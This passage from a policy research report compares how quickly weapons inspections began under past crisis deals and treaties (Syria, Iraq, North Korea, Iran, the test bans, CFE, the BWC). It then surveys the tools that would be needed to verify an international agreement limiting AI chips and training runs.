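| Iran, interim deal | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 57 | IAEA | Political agreement, alongside its safeguards agreement |
| Iran, full deal | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 | 186 | IAEA | Political agreement, endorsed in Resolution 2231 |

The dates in the third column mark different kinds of events. For Syria, 1 October is the day the team reached Damascus, and its first site visits came later. For North Korea, 28 November is the day the IAEA confirmed the freeze. Inspectors were already working in Iran when both deals were made, so the Iranian dates mark when they began to verify the new limits.

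### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a framework for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day and promised to follow its terms immediately. According to RFE/RL (2013), the Syrian government denied responsibility for the attack but gave up the weapons under the threat of Western strikes.

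The OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council approved the plan on 27 September. Four days later, 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff drove from Beirut to Damascus, according to the OPCW's *News release from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2013). The Syrian government had issued their visas and helped with the journey. The OPCW had been inspecting chemical weapons sites for sixteen years, so it could send experienced staff with equipment they knew.

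Their first job was to check a list of sites that the Syrian government had supplied (Mail & Guardian, *Syria chemical disarmament team begins mission*, 2013). They spent the first working day on security, health hazards and plans for disabling the production plants (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *Chemical weapons team gets down to work in Syria*, 2013). After ten days they had inspected three sites, and a second group had brought the team to about 60 people (OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW-UN press release [update] on the advance team in Syria* (2013)). Measuring the lag to the site visits instead of the arrival would lengthen it by at most ten days, to under four weeks.

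By the end of October inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites on Syria's list. The civil war made the other two too dangerous to reach. Syrian workers had wrecked the production equipment under supervision, in time for the 1 November deadline. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW-UN Joint Mission closed that September, less than a year after the two organisations set it up.

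The mission dealt with the weapons Syria had declared, and the declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW created a separate team to look for gaps, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration as the team asked questions. One amendment added a plant for making ricin. In April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left, a sarin attack killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW's team eventually raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 of them were still open when President Assad fled the country in December 2024.

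The new government promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting undeclared locations in 2025. By then the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have played some part in the programme, over four times as many as Syria had first listed. A year after Assad's fall, it still could not confirm that the declaration was complete. Monitoring had begun 17 days after the deal, but more than twelve years later the OPCW had still not reached a confident finding of compliance.

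### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had. The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

The IAEA's first team arrived in mid-May and went to Tuwaitha, a research centre the agency had inspected before the war. UNSCOM's first team, which was looking for chemical weapons, arrived on 9 June, 67 days after the resolution. UNSCOM did not exist in March, yet it was only about four weeks slower than the IAEA, which had three decades of experience. It moved quickly by borrowing specialists from governments instead of recruiting and training its own, much as the Pentagon had reassigned serving officers for the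 INF Treaty.

Inspectors took longer to find the secret programme than to arrive in Iraq. In late June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes in July. In September, a team in Baghdad found documents about weapon design. When the inspectors refused to hand over the papers, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days. Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

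The Security Council also wanted permanent monitoring to keep Iraq from rebuilding its programmes after the inspectors had destroyed them. It approved the plans in October 1991, but Iraq refused to accept them until November 1993. UNSCOM then needed most of a year to install cameras and air samplers and draw up a record of each site. It reported the system provisionally operational in October 1994, three and a half years after Resolution 687. The same inspectorates had carried out their first inspection about six weeks after that resolution.

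Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which hired staff, ran training courses and studied its predecessor's files, but had no access to Iraq for almost three years. By the autumn of 2002 the United States was preparing to invade, and on 8 November the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in Resolution 1441. The Council told the inspectors to resume work within 45 days, and they resumed after 19 days.

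That figure depends heavily on the starting date. The lag is 1,076 days if counted from the December 1999 resolution that created UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC did most of its preparation during that time, and counting from Resolution 1441 leaves that work out of the lag.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections before the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003. On 7 March the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search later found no stockpiles. The inspectors had arrived quickly enough, but they needed more time to reach a finding than the American government would allow.

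### Freezes in North Korea and Iran

In North Korea and Iran, inspectors first had to confirm that certain activities had stopped at known facilities, which is a much smaller task than accounting for a whole weapons programme.

By June 1994 the dispute over North Korea's plutonium had brought the United States close to war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and won a promise that the IAEA's inspectors could stay. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its reactors and related plants in exchange for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze, and an IAEA team confirmed on 28 November that work had stopped. The freeze covered five facilities, and the inspectors were already familiar with the main ones.

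To get this agreement, the United States accepted that North Korea would not have to satisfy the IAEA about how much plutonium it had already made until the new reactors were well advanced. They never got that far. The seals and cameras at Nyongbyon also could not detect work at other sites. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year. By then the freeze had kept the plutonium plants idle for eight years.

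Iran's interim deal of 24 November 2013 was also a freeze. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% and to limit other work for six months, and received some sanctions relief. The IAEA was already inspecting Iran's enrichment plants under a safeguards agreement that had been in force since 1974. Even so, the governments needed until 12 January to settle the technical details, and the deal took effect eight days later. Inspectors confirmed the first steps that day and then began visiting the enrichment plants daily.

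The full deal took 186 days to take effect, mainly because Iran had to dismantle equipment first. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA checked each step and reported on 16 January 2016 that Iran had finished. It makes little sense to measure the time to first monitoring in this case, because inspectors had been in Iran all along.

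Iran also agreed to apply its Additional Protocol provisionally from that day. It had done so once before, from December 2003 to February 2006, and it stopped again in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It has never brought the protocol into force. Provisional application gave inspectors wider access from the first day, but Iran could withdraw it almost as quickly.

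### What the fast starts had in common

All six cases relied on people who already knew how to inspect. The OPCW and the IAEA had standing inspectorates, UNMOVIC had spent years rebuilding one, and UNSCOM borrowed its experts. The tools they needed, such as tests for sarin and seals for reactors, already existed too.

The inspectors also knew where to start. Syria handed over a list of sites, North Korea's plants were visible from space, and the IAEA had kept files on Tuwaitha and on Iran's enrichment plants for years. In each case the first task was narrow enough for a small team. In Syria, nineteen inspectors could check the listed sites and watch workers cut up machinery, though they could not have searched the country for hidden weapons.

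Finally, each government let inspectors in. Syria and Iraq did so under threat of attack and a Security Council order. North Korea and Iran received something in return, although North Korea also had reason to fear American strikes and Iran was under heavy sanctions. The threat of attack alone was not always enough. Iraq obstructed inspectors throughout 1991, even though a large foreign army had only recently left its territory.

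The urgency of each crisis sped up the inspectors' arrival by getting the Security Council to vote and helping inspectors get visas and vehicles. But North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, when the crisis was just as urgent and the IAEA had trained people ready to go, and Iraq kept UNMOVIC waiting for almost three years. An emergency can shorten the steps that depend on foreign ministries and inspectorates, but it doesn't help if the government being inspected prefers the crisis to the inspection. Iran has provided the clearest test of this since 2025.

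### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's June 2026 report. The memorandum's contents come from a transcript in Axios' *READ* (2026), its expiry from the Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), and the September vote from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

| Date | Event |
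|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites and the United States joins in on 22 June. The IAEA stops inspecting and withdraws its staff |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands information on Iran's uranium. Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day |
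| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and inspections stop |
| 17 June 2026 | The United States and Iran agree on a memorandum that ends the war and opens 60 days of nuclear talks |
| 17 August 2026 | The memorandum expires without a nuclear deal |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board votes 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council |

Inspectors did return for a time. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that they had been back to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). By late February 2026 Iran had admitted them at least once to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The attacks of 28 February ended these visits. Since then, inspectors are known to have inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power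 plant, most recently from 12 to 15 September.

Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites, which held the most important material, since June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month. They have not seen it for almost eighteen months, and the agency cannot say where it is or how much remains.

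Satellite images have been a poor substitute. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular traffic around a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked.

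Given how ready the IAEA was, this should have been one of the fastest cases. The agency has inspectors who know Iran's facilities, a safeguards agreement in force, and a list of 22 declared facilities. In November 2026 it said it was fully prepared to resume inspections at short notice (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States and three European governments told the agency's board that no technical obstacle remained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

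Iran disputes this. Its ambassador told the board in September that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Its more persistent objection is political. It will not discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Iran also wants the agency to protect confidential information, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government that expects another attack has some reason to fear that an inspector's report could help the attacker choose targets.

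The June memorandum came closest to repeating the earlier successes. It followed a war, and both governments wanted a settlement. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), Grossi indicated a week after it was agreed that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal. No final deal followed. Threats and urgency had helped get inspectors into Syria in 17 days, but they did not get inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. One likely reason is that Syria's government gave up its weapons to avoid an attack, whereas Iran had already been attacked twice and had no assurance that access would prevent a third attack.

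The Security Council is unlikely to make Iran comply. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Council and can veto any resolution, as the Arms Control Association points out. By contrast, Russia helped write the 2013 plan for Syria.

### Why fast and slow cases do not average

The six crisis cases took about 60 days on average. Six treaties with usable dates took an average of about 1,314 days from signature to first inspection or flight (INF, New START, Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Open Skies). The average for all twelve is 687 days, which would be a poor forecast for either kind of agreement because it is more than three times as long as the slowest crisis case took and less than a fifth of the wait for Open Skies.

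The crisis average is also too low, even as a guide to crises. These cases are famous because inspectors arrived, and the average leaves out failures such as Iran since June 2025 and North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993, which would enter the calculation with no end date.

A more fundamental difference is that only the weaker side was inspected. Syria, Iraq, North Korea and Iran had to open their sites, while the much stronger governments pressing them did not. The United States and Russia negotiated the Syrian framework without offering inspectors access to any of their own facilities. The Security Council members who drafted the orders to Iraq could make them as intrusive as they liked, because inspectors would never use those powers against them.

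Great powers bargain differently when inspections are mutual. START I's inspection protocol ran to 74 pages, as Mayhew and colleagues note. Each government knew that every right it demanded would also apply to its own bases. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be similar. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not order either of them to admit inspectors, and neither could credibly threaten to bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war.

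The tools would also be different. Every fast case reused methods that inspectors had practised for years, but many methods for AI are still at the pilot stage and no standing inspectorate exists. Baker argues for building a limited verification system early, with powers that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. UNMOVIC had trained staff ready when Iraq gave way, which supports setting up the inspectorate early, although Iraq gave way because it faced invasion.

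The INF Treaty is therefore a better guide than Syria to the minimum delay for an agreement between two great powers. Even its 206-day delay depended on support from both leaders and on missiles that were easy to count.

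## Restraint before anyone could inspect

Even under the INF Treaty, each government had to trust the other for months before it could send inspectors. Other agreements have required trust for many years, and some did not provide for inspectors. Some of these held up well anyway, but others gave one side time to hide or build weapons before anyone could check.

### Limits fitted to existing tools

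In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing with no treaty and no inspections. The three governments were negotiating a test ban in Geneva at the time, and the pause rested only on public statements. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by the pause but would give notice before testing. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union said it would resume testing, and it exploded a device two days later.

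The end of the testing pause was obvious without inspectors. But the Soviet Union had been able to prepare a large series of tests while the others were still observing the moratorium, and within two months it set off the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

The Geneva talks had stalled over how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States would not go below seven. They also disagreed about who should be on the inspection teams, how large an area they could search and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. American underground tests had shown that telling small explosions from earthquakes was harder than experts had thought.

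In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, which avoided the issue of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The negotiators then finished the text in ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force 66 days later, on 10 October. It covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could detect violations.

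The United States had been improving those systems since 1959 under a programme called Vela, which worked on seismic detection, other ground-based sensors and satellites. The first two Vela satellites went up a week after the treaty entered into force, carrying X-ray, gamma-ray and neutron detectors to look for explosions in space. The United States already had aircraft that collected radioactive debris from tests in the atmosphere, which had revealed the first Soviet test in 1949. The satellites were launched about ten weeks after the treaty was signed, but the programme had begun four years earlier.

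The National Security Archive writes that by leaving out underground tests, the treaty made them routine and so helped both countries develop new weapons. Some of these tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that kept the two governments from criticising each other in public over these leaks. The treaty survived partly because neither side insisted on perfect compliance.

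SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles, also based its terms on what each side could already see. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed its two parts on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,618, and it also capped submarine launch tubes.

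Missile silos take a long time to dig and cannot move, so satellites could count them. Both governments had flown reconnaissance satellites since the early 1960s, and the American ones later monitored both agreements, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. The Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. But it did not require changes to current construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue.

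Satellites could detect a silo more easily than they could show its purpose. When the Soviet Union dug silos of an unfamiliar design, American officials suspected they were extra missile launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the silos among the alleged infractions. Soviet officials said they were launch-control posts, and the United States accepted that explanation in 1977, after several years of discussion and further intelligence.

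SALT I also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries added thousands of warheads in the following years without breaking the agreement.

### A treaty observed for 14 years before it was binding

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It entered into force more than 16 years later, on 11 December 1990. Much of the delay came from an American dispute about verification, which *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes in detail.

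The limit was to take effect in the spring of 1976, and the United States used the time before then to test weapons two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told the Senate that these tests had provided enough data for the warheads of two new missiles and for a new bomb. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. After that, neither side had much need for larger tests, which made the limit easier to comply with.

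In 1976 each government announced that it would keep to the 150-kiloton limit until the treaty was ratified, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). This worked much like provisional application, but without a formal agreement. Over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

Seismic stations abroad could easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. Measuring its size was harder. Analysts first averaged the strength of the signal at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and then worked out the yield, q, from a formula:

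M = a + b log q + c

They derived a and b from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The last term, c, corrects for differences in the rock. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cooler rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so the same bomb looks bigger there. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

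When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. A year later the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still come out above the limit, but all are within the range of random error for tests at or below it.

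The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem and agreed that, on ratification, each government would give the other the yields of two explosions in each distinct testing area. Analysts could then have calibrated the formula for Soviet rock. But the Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because senators doubted the measurements. President Carter had also withdrawn the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

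Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. The seismic method was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It had the same chance of measuring above 600, and a government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go.

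The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this accuracy good enough. They reasoned that seismic stations would detect a sustained programme of oversized tests, and that a single undetected test would give the Soviet Union little military advantage.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Analysts can estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

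The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements. To resolve the argument over verification, the two governments agreed to each measure one explosion at the other's test site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

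The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each country sent scientists to the other's site and measured both explosions with its own version of the on-site method, according to FAS. The two countries could also compare their results with seismic readings from distant stations.

In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit, and the CORRTEX readings were within the method's margin of error. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic data, very close to the on-site results.

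The experiment showed that each side would let the other's scientists work at its test site. It did not make CORRTEX look clearly superior, although the White House said it had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). In June 1990 the governments agreed on new protocols that allowed both on-site and seismic measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. By then the US government had softened its accusation, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" Soviet violations.

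The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. American inspectors then had the right to measure Soviet explosions, but there were no more tests to measure.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the verification dispute to delay a complete test ban. The CORRTEX method needs a hole next to the bomb, so it could not detect secret tests. Both favoured a complete ban, but a former Pentagon official made much the same point in 1988, writing that some officials welcomed the method's limitations because time spent on it would help hold off a ban. If they are right, better instruments alone would not have shortened the delay by much.

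### Equipment moved before the signing

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe covered territory only as far east as the Ural Mountains. In 1990, during the last months of negotiation, the Soviet Union moved tanks, artillery and other equipment across that line. One chapter of the history on the Federation of American Scientists site puts the total at more than 50,000 pieces, and another at more than 57,000. The move was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet. No other country did this.

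The other governments learned the full extent on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, when delegates exchanged data in Vienna. The Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items lower than American officials had expected. Soviet diplomats said the army had sent 8,000 tanks to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, and had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection had also fallen, from about 1,500 to under 1,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

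The Soviet Union had also reassigned some equipment that remained in Europe and argued that the treaty no longer covered it:

| Assigned to | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,791 | 0 |

Some of the movement had an innocent explanation, since the Soviet Union was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and cutting its forces anyway, as FAS's *The CFE Treaty* points out. Its foreign minister had also described the transfers in a letter to Washington in October. But because of the timing, other governments suspected that the army wanted to save equipment from destruction. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the reassigned equipment and made a political pledge, outside the treaty, to destroy or convert about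 14,500 items east of the Urals.

Faster inspections after signature would not have prevented this, because a government had months to move its equipment across the treaty's boundary once negotiators had settled it.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972. A British draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union left it out of the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union was already violating the convention when it entered into force in March 1975.

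A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work. It employed 50,000 people, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

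Better evidence came from a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. In May 1990 the American and British governments privately confronted Moscow, and Soviet officials drafted a false denial. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later defected, took the draft to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true, according to a presentation at CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after 17 years of violations. Outsiders still do not know what has happened at three Russian military laboratories since then, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

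The lack of inspections also meant that a government that kept the rules could not prove it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed its programme had continued in secret, and that belief gave them another reason to pursue their own.

The convention still has no verification system, more than 54 years after signature. Negotiations on a protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again, with verification as one of seven topics. The group works by consensus, and it failed to complete its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

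By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, including almost all the paragraphs on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Those paragraphs describe what future discussions of verification might cover, so even full agreement on them would not start laboratory inspections. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the term "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

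The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). If they do, the report will go to a review conference in 2027. An Italian ambassador warned in August that the whole process could implode without consensus.

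### A rough test for a tolerable gap

American officials did not expect to catch every violation of the Cold War treaties. CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying SALT I's successor, describes verification as adequate if it protects the substance of the agreement. The Nixon and Ford administrations used similar reasoning when they accepted imprecise measurements of Soviet tests. A simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, extends this idea to delays. A gap in monitoring is tolerable if

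g × L < A

where g is what a cheater gains per month, L is the number of months without adequate monitoring, and A is the smallest lead that would matter.

Suppose two governments agree to limit their AI chips, and a cheater could secretly add 4,000 chips a month. Monitoring will take 18 months to cover every data centre, and a hidden lead would start to matter at 100,000 chips. The cheater could gain 4,000 × 18 = 72,000 chips in that time, so the delay is tolerable, as any delay under 25 months would be. But if the cheater started hoarding when negotiations began, eight months before signature, the total would be 104,000. The Soviet transfers in 1990 are a reason to count those months. If monitoring never begins, as under the Biological Weapons Convention, any steady gain will eventually exceed the 100,000-chip threshold.

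Partial detection can deter cheating long before the monitoring system is complete, but the formula treats monitoring as either adequate or absent. Satellites might spot a new data centre, or an employee might reveal a violation, as the Biopreparat scientist did. The monthly gain may also change over time, particularly if each advance in AI speeds up the next.

It also leaves out retaliation. The other side might respond to signs of cheating by building more chips, which would reduce the cheater's lead but could end the agreement. Baker points out that weak monitoring can also tempt a government to cheat first because it expects its rival to cheat. Both sides might then break the agreement even though neither could gain a meaningful lead.

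Finally, the formula leaves out reputation. A government that expects to negotiate again has something to lose by cheating even when the immediate gain is large. After the data exchange in Vienna, for example, other delegations began to question Soviet claims about naval and coastal units that they might otherwise have accepted.

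## What would have to be built to verify an AI agreement

After signing an AI agreement, two governments would have to rely on trust until they could verify compliance. How long that takes depends on which monitoring tools they need and how many already exist. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) offers a concrete example. The United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and each would let the other monitor its declared runs. The agreement would ban undeclared runs above the threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a stricter agreement that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, but it would need many of the same checks.

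Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work that their owner described?
- Do the declared models have the properties that the agreement requires?
- Can inspectors account for all the computing done in known data centres?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips?

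### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can't reliably answer any of these questions until they know where the chips are. In the low-tech approach, each government would list its AI data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and check the identifiers of a random sample. Cameras would then show whether anyone removed chips between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could start this immediately if they were willing to grant access. Counting new chips would be fairly easy, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central register.

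Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. This would spare governments some inspections, but it works only if each chip can keep a secret key that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such a key against a determined government.

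The same records help inspectors search for hidden sites. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have made and how many are in declared data centres, they can work out how many are still to be found. Satellites, electricity records and informants can help find them, though satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips over looking for suspicious buildings.

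### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector standing next to a rack of chips cannot see what they are computing. One solution is for the data centre's operator to keep a log of every job. Inspectors then choose a sample of jobs and rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the log was accurate for those jobs.

The inspectors also have to show that the unexplained chip time in the log is too short for a forbidden run. Researchers call this compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the agreement sets its threshold at 1 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of the time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At that rate, the unexplained total would reach 1.08 million by the end of the third month, so the inspectors would have to explain more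 of the time or find other evidence that the leftover hours did not belong to a single run.

Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, could help show that the log is complete. To protect the operator's secrets, the tap would give inspectors only a fingerprint of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask to have a sample checked against the fingerprints.

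Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the traffic in and out of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside it would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%. Automated stock trading networks already use similar fast taps. The short copper cables between neighbouring chips are harder to tap, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

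A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can communicate. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' written questions does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. However, the limits could hinder permitted work, such as generating video, and might stop working if training methods changed.

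To test a declared model, evaluators need to know that it is the same model the company uses, and the company needs to know that they cannot copy it. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both sides have approved while keeping each side's data hidden from the other, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this protection may not hold against a government. They add that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so a secure test of the right model could still miss a dangerous ability.

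Inspectors would also have to keep up with improvements in training. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, if the governments waited three years for better monitoring tools, a training run of a given size could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when the deal was signed. The governments would have to lower the threshold during the wait, and each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection.

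### Which tools could be ready first

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, a full version of any layer could verify an agreement on its own, and several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

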